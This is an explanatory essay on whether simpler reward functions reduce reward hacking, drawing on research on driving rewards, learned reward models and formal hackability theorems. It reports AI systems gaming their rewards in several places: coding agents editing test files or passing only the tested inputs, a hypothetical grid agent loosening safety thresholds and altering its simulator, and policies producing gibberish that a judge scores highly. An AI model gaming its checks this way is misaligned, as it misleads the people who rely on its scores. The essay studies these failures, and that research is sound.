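# The argument that simpler reward functions reduce reward hacking, and the evidence for it

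## What the claim says

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function gives the result a numerical score, and training adjusts the system so that later attempts score higher. Sometimes a system scores highly without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Since at least 2016, some researchers have argued that reward hacking becomes more of a problem as reward functions become more complicated. This seems to imply that designers should keep reward functions simple, though whether that is good advice depends a lot on what "simple" means.

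### Rewards, proxies and hacking

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, introduces the method with a household robot that gets a positive reward for carrying a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. In chess, the reward can simply be +1 for a win. Training adjusts the system's policy, its way of choosing actions, with the aim of collecting as much reward as possible over time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the system has done and observed so far to probabilities for its next action.

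The true reward is the score that would, in principle, express exactly what the designers want the robot to achieve. Usually nobody can compute it, or not often enough to train on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of open research problems, gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after looking over the result for a few hours. No one will spend those hours on every training attempt, so training has to use a proxy reward, a score that is quicker to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

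Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the subject, write the difference between the two as a "proxy gap":

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Here x is the situation or prompt, y is what the system does, r* is the true reward and r̃ is the proxy. A gap does no damage on its own. If the proxy always came to exactly half the true reward, the gap could be large and the two would still rank every pair of outputs the same way. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve that ranking. Hacking, put loosely, is raising the proxy in a way that lowers the true reward or fails to raise it. (A stricter mathematical definition asks whether any gain in the proxy could ever come with a loss in the true reward.)

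If the designers reward the cleaning robot for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes and earn a perfect proxy reward while the office stays dirty. If they reward it for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. Amodei and colleagues also imagine designers who reward the robot for using bleach because bleach use usually goes along with successful cleaning. That robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Each of these behaviors is a valid way to score under the rule the designers wrote, not a malfunction.

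### The statement of 2016

Amodei and colleagues made the claim in passing. After listing several sources of reward hacking, they wrote that such problems might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the day, or that developers could correct them without much harm. For instance, a company whose ad-placement system has an obviously broken feedback loop loses some revenue until someone replaces it. But they warned that "the problem may become more severe with more complicated reward functions" and with agents that act over longer timescales.

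That warning is hedged and has no experiment behind it. It also names two causes, long timescales and complicated reward functions, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other. For example, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for language models that use software tools, made tasks harder with more steps, larger data and tighter budgets, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited shortcuts rose from 0% to 1.8%, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 it rose from 0.6% to 3.4%. Rates also rose as the testers chained more tasks together. These results fit the part of the warning about long timescales. They have no bearing on complicated reward functions, because the testers made the honest solution more complicated, not the reward function.

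A well-known comparison in the 2016 paper is open to a similar mix-up. Amodei and colleagues observe that bugs become more likely as a computer program grows more complex, and that a workable hack likewise becomes more likely with "the complexity of the agent and its available strategies". The comparison is about the complexity of the agent, not of the reward function. If the cleaning robot's reward stays at a single line but the robot gets better arms, an internet connection and a longer working day, it has more ways to score without cleaning. Their example is that a player can, in principle, execute arbitrary computer code from inside the game Super Mario. An agent capable of that has a strategy that nobody would think of from reading the score rules. A longer reward function may well contain more mistakes too, and people do give that as a reason for the claim, but the 2016 comparison doesn't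 make that argument.

One of the paper's proposed defences makes the reward more complicated. It combines several rewards, which "may be more difficult to hack and more robust". These could be different physical implementations of the same function, or different proxies for the same informal goal, and designers could combine them by taking the average, the minimum or some quantile. If the cleaning robot had a second score from a ceiling camera, and its reward was the lower of the two, it could no longer gain by closing its eyes. It could still gain by sliding the mess under a rug, where neither camera would see it. Amodei and colleagues worry about this kind of behaviour, which affects all the rewards together.

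The 2016 paper makes a related point about robots that see only part of the office. There is always a reward function that depends only on what the robot does and observes and is equivalent to the true objective, but it often involves complicated dependencies over long stretches of time and is too hard to use in practice. In that case, using a simple reward in place of the faithful, complicated one allows hacking. The paper therefore supports "simpler is safer" less strongly than the one sentence suggests.

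### Five meanings of "complicated"

Part of the difficulty is that a reward function can be complicated in at least five ways:

- It can have many terms, meaning separate components that the designers add up or weigh against each other. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, report that rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20, and use fewer than 10 themselves.
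- It can pay for steps along the way as well as for the outcome. In the dungeon game NetHack, designers can reward only the final goal of bringing an amulet back to the surface, or they can also pay for killing monsters and collecting gold.
- It can be a learned network with many parameters, such as a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.
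- It can refer to an abstract concept. "The reply is polite" is harder to pin down than "the reply is under 100 words".
- Elaborate machinery can compute it. Even the score of a board game has to come from some sensor or set of transistors, as Amodei and colleagues point out, and an agent that can reach the sensor can change the score.

Researchers call a reward sparse if it comes only with the final outcome and dense if it comes at many steps. Designers add rewards for partial progress, a practice called shaping, because sparse rewards can be useless for learning. In NetHack, the simplest reward would be for reaching the final goal, called Ascension. Ascension is easy to detect, but Dharna and colleagues explain that it is so rare that an agent rewarded for nothing else gets no signal to learn from. Designers therefore tend to use the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring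 agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters.

Some of these properties tend to occur together. Rewards for abstract concepts such as politeness often use a learned network, because nobody knows how to write a formula for them. But a person can judge politeness without a network, and a network can be trained to recognise something concrete, such as a mug in a sink. The table compares five common rewards on these properties.

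| Reward | Terms | When it comes | Learned network? | Abstract concept? | What computes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascension in NetHack | One | At the end | No | No | The game program |
| NetHack game score | Several | Along the way | No | No | The game program |
| Humanoid walking reward | From under 10 to over 20 | At every step | No | No | A physics simulator |
| Reward model for chatbot answers | One output | After the answer | Yes | Yes | A network, trained on human ratings |
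| Software tests | One pass-or-fail result | After the code runs | No | No | Test files, the program that runs them and the computer that holds both |

In the software tests row, a developer can reward a coding model with 1 if its code passes every test and 0 otherwise. This is a verifiable reward, meaning that a fixed check computes it, and by most of the table's columns it is about as simple as a reward can be. But computing it takes a good deal of code, and the model can often access some of that code. Leike and colleagues distinguish reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function counts as good, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. That process includes the human feedback, the observations, the code and the machine register that holds the number. A coding model can game the tests by writing a program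 that handles only the inputs they happen to include, and it can tamper with the reward by editing the test files. Preventing that tampering requires better protection of the files, which a shorter reward formula does not provide.

The walking reward is nearly the opposite. It may have two dozen terms to balance, but each is a plain measurement, such as forward speed or foot height. Seo and colleagues shortened theirs mainly because long rewards are hard to tune and make training brittle. Those are good reasons to simplify a reward, but they are unrelated to hacking.

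Reward hacking also depends on the environment, which none of the five properties describes. Dharna and colleagues give the example of rewarding an agent for items it collects along a path, which seems a reasonable way to get it to follow the path. But if the items reappear after a while, the agent gets more reward by staying where it is and collecting the same ones again. The reward formula is the same whether or not the items reappear, so a designer couldn't use any measure of its complexity to tell which version of the game is safe.

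### How often, and how bad

"More severe" is ambiguous as well. It could mean that hacking happens more often or that it does more harm when it happens.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) measured both how often reward hacking occurs and how severe it is. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes, or single runs, from games, simulated robots and other test environments, and found hacking in 21.3% of them. About 82% of the cases were of low to medium severity and fewer than 4% were critical, so a change to the reward could halve the rate of hacking without preventing any of the critical cases.

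A single rate can also obscure differences between kinds of reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how developers evaluate language models, lists exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible test cases, manipulating the computer environment and neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and advises against pooling them into one number. That seems right, because a rate that counts a padded answer and a doctored test file as one incident each is hard to interpret.

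How much harm a hack does depends heavily on how capable the system is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most reported examples have been benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They worry about very capable systems, and imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent would need competence to do serious damage, because if it acted at random it would struggle to get even one change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), proposes two reference points for measuring the harm: the value people would have had if they had never deployed the system, and the usually far lower value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase ends up slightly below the first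 point, which is bad but not a catastrophe. An outcome closer to the second point has undone more of what people had built up.

On this scale, a hack can be harmless. A robot that cleans nine messes and hides the tenth has hacked its reward, but the office is still cleaner than it would have been without the robot.

Some people treat frequent small hacks as a warning of rare large ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that takes this view, and that also found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The inference is plausible but needs separate evidence. For the claim about complicated rewards, it matters whether an experiment measured how often hacks occur or how severe they are, because a reward with 20 terms might offer many small exploits where a reward with one term offers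 a single ruinous one.

### Simplicity is not coverage

Coverage is the share of what the designers care about that the reward function measures at all. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things. Each added penalty improves coverage but makes the reward function longer. Leaving out all the penalties keeps it short but gives the robot no incentive to avoid damaging anything else in the room.

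*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. The true reward is the sum of four things the designers care about: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of these quantities at 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If none of the quantities can go below zero, the highest possible true reward is 20, with each quantity at 5. A system that maximises an equal-weighted proxy instead raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and lets the other two fall to zero. This raises the proxy from 10 to about 14.1 but lowers the true reward from 20 to about 14.1. The paper's general result is that, under certain conditions on the limits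 and on what people value, the loss can be arbitrarily large if the neglected quantities can fall far enough.

The proxy in this example is very simple, just the sum of two terms, and its flaw is what it omits. Wang and colleagues go further and argue that reward hacking happens because developers force complex human values into simple scores and then push models to maximise them. For example, a score that checks only the final answer may be the same for a valid proof and a fabricated argument. On a quick reading, this is the opposite of the 2016 warning that complicated rewards were the danger.

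The two views conflict less than they appear to, because removing redundant terms from a reward function doesn't reduce its coverage, while dropping things that people care about does. The most defensible form of the claim is therefore that, of two reward functions that cover the same things, the simpler one should be hacked less. This is awkward to test, since the easiest way to simplify a reward function is to stop measuring something.

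## The reasons given for the claim

People who expect simpler reward functions to reduce hacking give at least five reasons. The reasons rely on different senses of "complicated", so an argument about reward functions with too many terms, for example, may not apply to learned reward functions.

### More parts, more flaws

The plainest argument is a matter of counting. Suppose that a reward function has k terms, and that each term has a probability p of containing a flaw the agent can exploit. If the flaws are independent, the probability that every term is sound is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one exploitable flaw is

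1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05, the probability is 5% for one term, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A long humanoid walking reward has about twenty terms.

The calculation assumes that a new term never closes a loophole in an older one, but designers often add terms to do exactly that. For instance, a penalty for covering the camera would stop the cleaning robot from gaining reward by blocking its view.

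To allow for this, let P be the probability that the reward function already has a loophole, and c the probability that a new term closes it. After the addition there is a loophole if the new term brings one, or if it doesn't but the old one survives:

P_new = p + (1 − p)(1 − c)P

The table keeps p at 5% and sets c at 20% in the last two columns. Both numbers are invented.

| Terms | No term closes a loophole | Terms can close loopholes, first term 5% likely to be flawed | Terms can close loopholes, first term certainly flawed |
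|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 28% |
| 20 | 64% | 21% | 21% |

Extra terms therefore raise the risk of reward hacking when the first term is nearly sound, and lower it a lot when the first term is badly flawed. The model is crude because it treats all existing loopholes as one thing that a new term either closes or leaves open, but a more detailed model would have the same two opposing effects.

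The original calculation also assumes that one flaw is enough for reward hacking. That is reasonable when designers add the terms up, because the agent can earn reward from the flawed term and neglect the others. It is wrong if the reward is the lowest of several scores, one of the defences that Amodei and colleagues proposed. If two scores each have an independent 5% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%, though in practice the flaws may well coincide, as with the mess under the rug.

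Removing redundancy doesn't always shorten a reward function. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving systems. They describe a hypothetical reward function that penalizes both collisions and repair costs, and so counts damage to the car twice. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the car, then dropping the last part because the repair penalty already includes it. This removes the redundancy but leaves three terms instead of two.

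This argument is about the number of terms in a reward function. If researchers added terms without changing what the function covers, and hacking didn't increase, that would count against the argument. Comparing existing projects would give weaker evidence, because difficult tasks tend to have long reward functions and, as the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found, difficulty can increase hacking by itself. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that difficulty increased hacking in most of five language models on Wordle and two other puzzles.

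### Paying for the method

Long-standing textbook advice is to reward what designers want achieved rather than how they think the agent should achieve it. Knox and colleagues quote a version of this advice from Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, and note that Sutton and Barto give it in almost the same words in the standard reinforcement learning textbook.

The reasoning is that training raises total reward, wherever the reward comes from. Designers may reward a step because it usually leads to the goal, but an agent can often collect that reward without reaching the goal. Suppose a chess program gets 1 point for winning and 0.1 for each piece it captures. A quick win with two captures scores 1.2. A long game in which the program captures 14 pieces and then loses scores 1.4, so training will favour the loss.

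This argument concerns rewards for steps along the way, not the number of terms. A driving reward could have separate terms for arriving, injuring people, using fuel and breaking the law, all outcomes that somebody cares about. Knox and colleagues explain that, if the weights are right, an agent that gives up some fuel economy to avoid a collision has improved the overall result. They contrast this with staying in the centre of a lane, which nobody wants for its own sake. If a car does that at the expense of something people do want, the result is worse.

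Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers clearly rewarded ways of driving as well as results. The rewarded habits included staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking other vehicles, never changing lanes and steering straight at all times. These habits can be bad in some situations. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. In one paper about a racing game, the researchers reported that their cars failed to find the best line partly because the cars always tried to stay in the centre of the track.

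Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, so the advice does not rule out all shaping. But Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the 13 papers, and none discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward.

There is also a serious argument against the claim. Marklund and colleagues are most worried about objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes, because a capable agent can reach an outcome by methods that nobody considered. In their energy-grid example, the reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that its code keeps passing. The reward function has no term for the agent's methods. Adding one, such as a large penalty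 for changing the safety thresholds, would have discouraged the first change.

The textbook advice therefore seems more convincing about bonuses than about penalties. An agent can collect a bonus for an intermediate step, perhaps repeatedly, while a penalty for a dangerous method gives it nothing to collect. Penalties can still have bad side effects, as the lane-changing example shows.

Rewarding only the final result can also reduce coverage. If designers care about the reasoning behind an answer, a reward for good steps measures something they want and could catch the fabricated arguments that Wang and colleagues warn about. If agents trained with intermediate rewards hacked no more often than agents trained only on the outcome of the same task, that would be evidence against the mechanism.

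### Setting the wrong prices

When a reward function adds up several terms, their weights determine how much of one thing the agent will give up for another. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term "misweighting" for a proxy that includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. For example, a traffic controller's reward might include both commute time and acceleration, the latter because it affects carbon emissions, but put too little weight on acceleration.

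The argument against complicated rewards is that each added term needs a weight, designers are bad at choosing weights, and an agent will favor behavior that raises its total reward by doing worse on one term to gain more on another. A reward with one term has no relative weights to get wrong, whereas a reward with 20 terms has 19 independent ratios between weights and 190 pairs of terms that the agent could trade against each other.

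Driving rewards show how wrong the weights in a reward function can be. Knox and colleagues compared two trips, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate the total reward for both trips in nine of the papers, and in seven of those the trip that crashed received the higher reward.

They then worked out how much risk each reward function would tolerate. If p is the probability of a successful trip, the car is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

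G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. None of the nine reward functions required the car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious would still have approved of a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

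*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 for a successful trip, a penalty of 10 for hitting another vehicle, and a penalty of 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked earns nothing and the danger is another vehicle, the same calculation gives a break-even probability of success of 10/35, or about 29%. A car that hit another vehicle on 70% of its trips would therefore still gain by driving. For driving to be worthwhile only if the car crashed on fewer than one trip in 10,000, the collision penalty would have to be about 250,000. The full reward also includes speed and progress terms, so this calculation only illustrates how the reward and penalties trade off and doesn't predict how the trained car drives.

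Designers have a practical reason for choosing low penalties. Early in training the car crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is very large, it may learn never to move. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the system learned a satisfactory policy. Weights chosen this way partly reflect what made training work, so they may be a poor guide to how much the designers care about a collision. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty at a level suited to real driving, then starting training with a much smaller one and raising it as the car improves.

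There is strong evidence, at least for driving, that designers choose the wrong weights for reward terms. It is less clear that using fewer terms would fix this, because leaving out a term gives it a weight of zero. If the correct weight for a collision is 1,000, any guess between 0 and 2,000 is closer than zero. Removing a term helps with weighting when the term duplicates another or rewards something nobody wants for its own sake.

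This mechanism also concerns the number of terms, although an agent can make a bad trade between just two. If this mechanism is responsible for hacking, correcting the weights should reduce it even if the number of terms stays the same.

### Searching for a learned reward's mistakes

A neural network that rewards an abstract concept such as politeness is complicated in two of the senses of "complicated". Amodei and colleagues list this kind of reward as a source of reward hacking. A network is most reliable on examples like those in its training data, but a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^500 different answers of 100 fragments each. The network will almost certainly score some of them far too high, and reinforcement learning may find these answers because it searches for high scores.

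The comparison is with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a calculation for small images made up of 3,072 numbers each. Suppose someone makes copies of an image by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number, and a classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong. A typical noisy copy is about 5.54 away from the original. For a linear classifier, the simplest kind, the nearest mistake is only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, most of which make no difference to the classifier, while a search can put the whole change in the one direction that matters. With three numbers instead of 3,072, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest mistake,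 so searching would have no such advantage.

The result holds for a linear model, so it doesn't come from the number of parameters in the network. Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks behaved much like the linear model in this respect. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a related limit for any model on a simple artificial dataset, linking the model's error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes similar results, in which smaller and smaller changes are enough to cause an error as the number of input dimensions grows. This geometry probably doesn't fully explain adversarial examples in practice, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes.

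The researcher Andrej Karpathy described a case from language model training in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Developers who want to reward each step of a solution must grade unfinished work, and many try using a language model as the judge. In Karpathy's example, the reward suddenly jumped, as if the model being trained had learned to solve every mathematics problem perfectly. Its solutions began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", and the judge gave them full marks. Karpathy thinks such a judge may work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

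In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for the same weakness and found it in a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. The nonsense their search produced scored 34 to 44 on average, depending on the version of the search, while answers written by GPT-5 scored about 17 and random nonsense scored about −3. Strange text therefore did not score well in general, and it took a search to find the strings that did.

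How far the search can go also matters. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, confined a search for adversarial images to realistic ones and found 90% fewer errors. The remaining errors tended to be difficult cases near the true boundary between categories. Developers often limit the search in a similar way when training language models, by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues left this penalty out and deliberately searched beyond ordinary language, so their experiment shows that the bad points exist but not that normal training would reach them.

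Another response is to repair the reward model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find low-quality answers that scored highly, then added those answers to the reward model's training data. This made the reward model more robust and later training more stable. Karpathy expects each repaired model to have further adversarial examples, although they would probably become harder to find.

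The argument seems sound, but much of it also applies to simple rewards. A rule that rewards any reply under 100 words gives full marks to 99 words of gibberish. Like a learned reward, it covers a vast space of outputs and is wrong about most of them. A learned reward differs in that its designers can't easily tell where it is wrong. The proposed mechanism would be less plausible if long training against a learned reward kept improving the true reward, or if a fixed rule for the same task led to just as much hacking. If the number of parameters were the problem, larger reward models should be easier to exploit than smaller ones trained on the same data.

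### Rewards that a person can check

A person can read a short formula, think about how an agent might exploit it, and change it before training begins. This gets harder as the formula grows, because the reader has to consider how the terms interact, and nobody can do it with a network of several billion parameters. The argument holds even if short rewards start with as many flaws as other rewards, as long as people find and fix more of the flaws in the short ones.

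The results for the driving rewards are discouraging. Comparing a crash with a parked car takes only a little arithmetic, yet seven of the nine reward functions failed the comparison, and most of the papers reviewed had appeared at leading conferences and journals. The formulas could be checked, but apparently nobody had made this comparison, or nobody had acted on the result. Still, Knox and colleagues could find the problem because the rewards were formulas. With a learned reward, they would have needed examples of both trips and had to hope the examples were typical.

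Reading the formula may not be enough anyway. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely thoroughly described the reward function, the conditions that end a trip, the length of a time step and how quickly future rewards lose value. For the other nine, they had to get the missing details from the researchers. Some hacks also depend on the environment, as with the reappearing items that Dharna and colleagues describe, so a reader who understood the whole reward function could still miss a bug in the physics simulator.

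A more basic difficulty, raised by Marklund and colleagues, is that a safe reward function for a very capable agent may need to contain far more information than anyone could read. Their theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must carry. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs as alternatives, since it may be unable to reach any particular one. For their coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes (a page of text holds a few kilobytes) and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

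The theorem assumes that the agent maximises the proxy perfectly and that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. The second assumption is unrealistic, though Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays very large even if the agent can generalise within groups of similar outcomes. The result doesn't favour long handwritten rewards, since a formula with 20 terms falls short of the requirement by almost as much as a formula with one. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy with only a little information can still improve on the starting point if designers limit the agent's capabilities by the right amount. A readable reward may therefore be good enough for a weaker agent but become dangerous as the agent gets more capable.

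A reward function is harder to read when it has more terms, and much harder when it is a learned network. Twenty plain measurements are tedious to check, while the parameters of a reward model are nearly impossible to check. Researchers could test whether a shorter reward helps designers by giving them short and long versions of the same reward and asking them to predict how agents will exploit each one. If their predictions were equally accurate for both, readability would be a weak reason to prefer the shorter version.

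## What has been proved about simplified rewards

Several researchers have formalised parts of this argument in small, idealised models. They have proved that when designers replace the true reward with a simpler one, it is almost always possible for an agent to score higher on the simpler reward while doing worse on the true one, although this conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

### When a simpler reward is safe

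Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hacking as a relation between two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under R₁, and J₂(π) for its total under R₂. The pair is hackable if the agent could adopt two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ would raise one reward and lower the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. The definition doesn't depend on how training gets from one policy to another.

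"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" defines "simplification" narrowly. R₂ simplifies R₁ if it never reverses R₁'s ranking of two policies, keeps all of R₁'s ties, and adds at least one new tie between policies that R₁ ranks differently. This has little to do with the length of a formula, since a reward with one term can make finer distinctions between policies than a reward with 20.

The main example in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" is a robot that can clean any combination of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward function is a list of three numbers, which are the rewards for cleaning each room in that order. Suppose the owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the designers reward only the attic and the bedroom, [1, 1, 0]. This proxy is safe because raising it never lowers the true reward. Any increase in the proxy is at least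 1, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1. Rewarding only the attic, [1, 0, 0], is unsafe because the proxy favors cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the two clean rooms.

Designers can also simplify a reward by ignoring differences in value. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

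Skalse and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb: designers can leave details out if those details combined matter less than any one of the things they include. This works when the included things are equally valuable. For example, a house might have two large rooms worth 5 each when clean and some cupboards worth 1 each, with a proxy that rewards cleaning only the two rooms. The proxy is safe if the house has four cupboards but unsafe if it has ten, because ten clean cupboards are worth more than one clean room. Designers who cut minor terms from a long reward function one at a time could therefore make it unsafe without any single cut looking serious.

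The rule can fail when the included things differ in value. If the true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [5, 4, 3] and the proxy is [5, 4, 0], the kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, so the rule is satisfied. But the proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, even though their true values are 5 and 7. A safer test is whether everything omitted adds up to no more than the smallest gap between two different proxy scores. That gap may be tiny in a reward with many finely graded terms.

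### Why chance removes the safe cases

The robot in these examples makes fixed choices, but many trained systems act partly at random. A language model, for instance, usually picks each word at random, using probabilities it learned in training. If the robot can randomly clean a room on some days and not on others, the two safe proxies become unsafe too.

| True reward | Proxy | With fixed choices | A change that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward |
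|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | Safe | From the kitchen every day to the attic one day in ten: proxy 0 to 0.1, true reward 1 to 0.1 |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Unsafe | From the bedroom and kitchen to the attic: proxy 0 to 1, true reward 2 to 1 |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | Safe | From the kitchen nine days in ten to the attic every day: proxy 0.9 to 1, true reward 1.8 to 1 |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Unsafe | From the kitchen to the attic and bedroom: proxy 1 to 2, true reward 3 to 2.5 |

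Skalse and colleagues considered environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can adopt any policy, including random ones. They proved that in every such environment, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies identically. In the first case, the agent can't learn anything from the reward that scores every policy the same, and in the second, neither reward is a simplification of the other.

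The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often the agent does things:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

A policy's score is the sum of R(s, a)F(s, a) over all states and actions, where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so (later occasions may count for less). Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and the policies that earn a given score under one reward function lie on a flat slice. Suppose the agent could vary a policy a little in every direction. If the slices for two reward functions cross at that policy's point, some nearby policies lie above one slice and below the other, so they are better by one reward and worse by the other. The two reward functions can avoid this disagreement only if their slices coincide around that point, and because the slices are flat, they must then coincide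 everywhere.

The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies whose score is within any fixed margin of the best, or to policies that take one particular action in each state with, say, 99% probability. This is because each group contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the group.

If the agent has only a finite list of policies, however, such as the deterministic ones, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as two of the policies behave differently. Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually turning the true reward into its opposite while avoiding constant rewards. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, so the reward function at the first tie hasn't reversed any rankings and can serve as the proxy.

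That guarantees one new tie, but the reward function may not be short or convenient. A simplification in the strict sense may not exist, because ties can force other ties. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, and any reward function that ties three of them also ties the fourth.

Training usually adjusts probabilities smoothly, so the result for random policies seems more relevant in practice. That result may not strictly apply to a neural network with too few parameters to vary its behaviour in every direction. Some infinite sets of policies limited in this way allow simplifications and others don't.

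The theorem gives no reason to think that a proxy with 20 terms is easier to hack than a proxy with one, since either is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Extra terms can even be harmless, as with potential-based shaping, which rewards progress without changing the ranking. The theorem also implies that making a reward narrow does not by itself make it safe. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if it is a proxy for everything people value.

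However, Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The dishwashing reward fails the test partly because an agent could, in principle, stop solving climate change and start washing dishes, but they point out that training is very unlikely to produce such an agent. Similarly, if the robot rewarded for cleaning the attic and bedroom starts by cleaning nothing and learns to clean both, the true reward rises from 0 to 2. The change in the table would happen only if the robot were already cleaning the kitchen and had some reason to stop.

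### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model an agent with limited resources, such as time. People value L quantities, but the agent maximizes a proxy that includes only J of them. In their example, a content recommender neglects diversity and well-being. If the world settles into a final state, every quantity missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little further and use the freed resources to raise a quantity the proxy includes.

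The harm depends on how low the minimum is and how the trade-offs change along the way. The loss can be arbitrarily large only if the minimum is low enough and moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for people overall. The second condition tends to hold when each further gain requires giving up more, or is worth less, than the one before.

A small example shows why the loss has no limit. Let a be advertising revenue and b community well-being, both measured from zero today. People care about a + b, and resources limit the two so that

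eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2

The proxy counts only revenue, which can rise to about 0.690 if well-being falls to −5 and to about 0.693 if well-being falls to −10. An agent that fully maximises the proxy will therefore lower well-being from −5 to −10 to gain 0.003 of revenue, even though the true total of revenue and well-being drops from −4.3 to −9.3. Lowering well-being further always allows slightly more revenue, but never more than 0.694.

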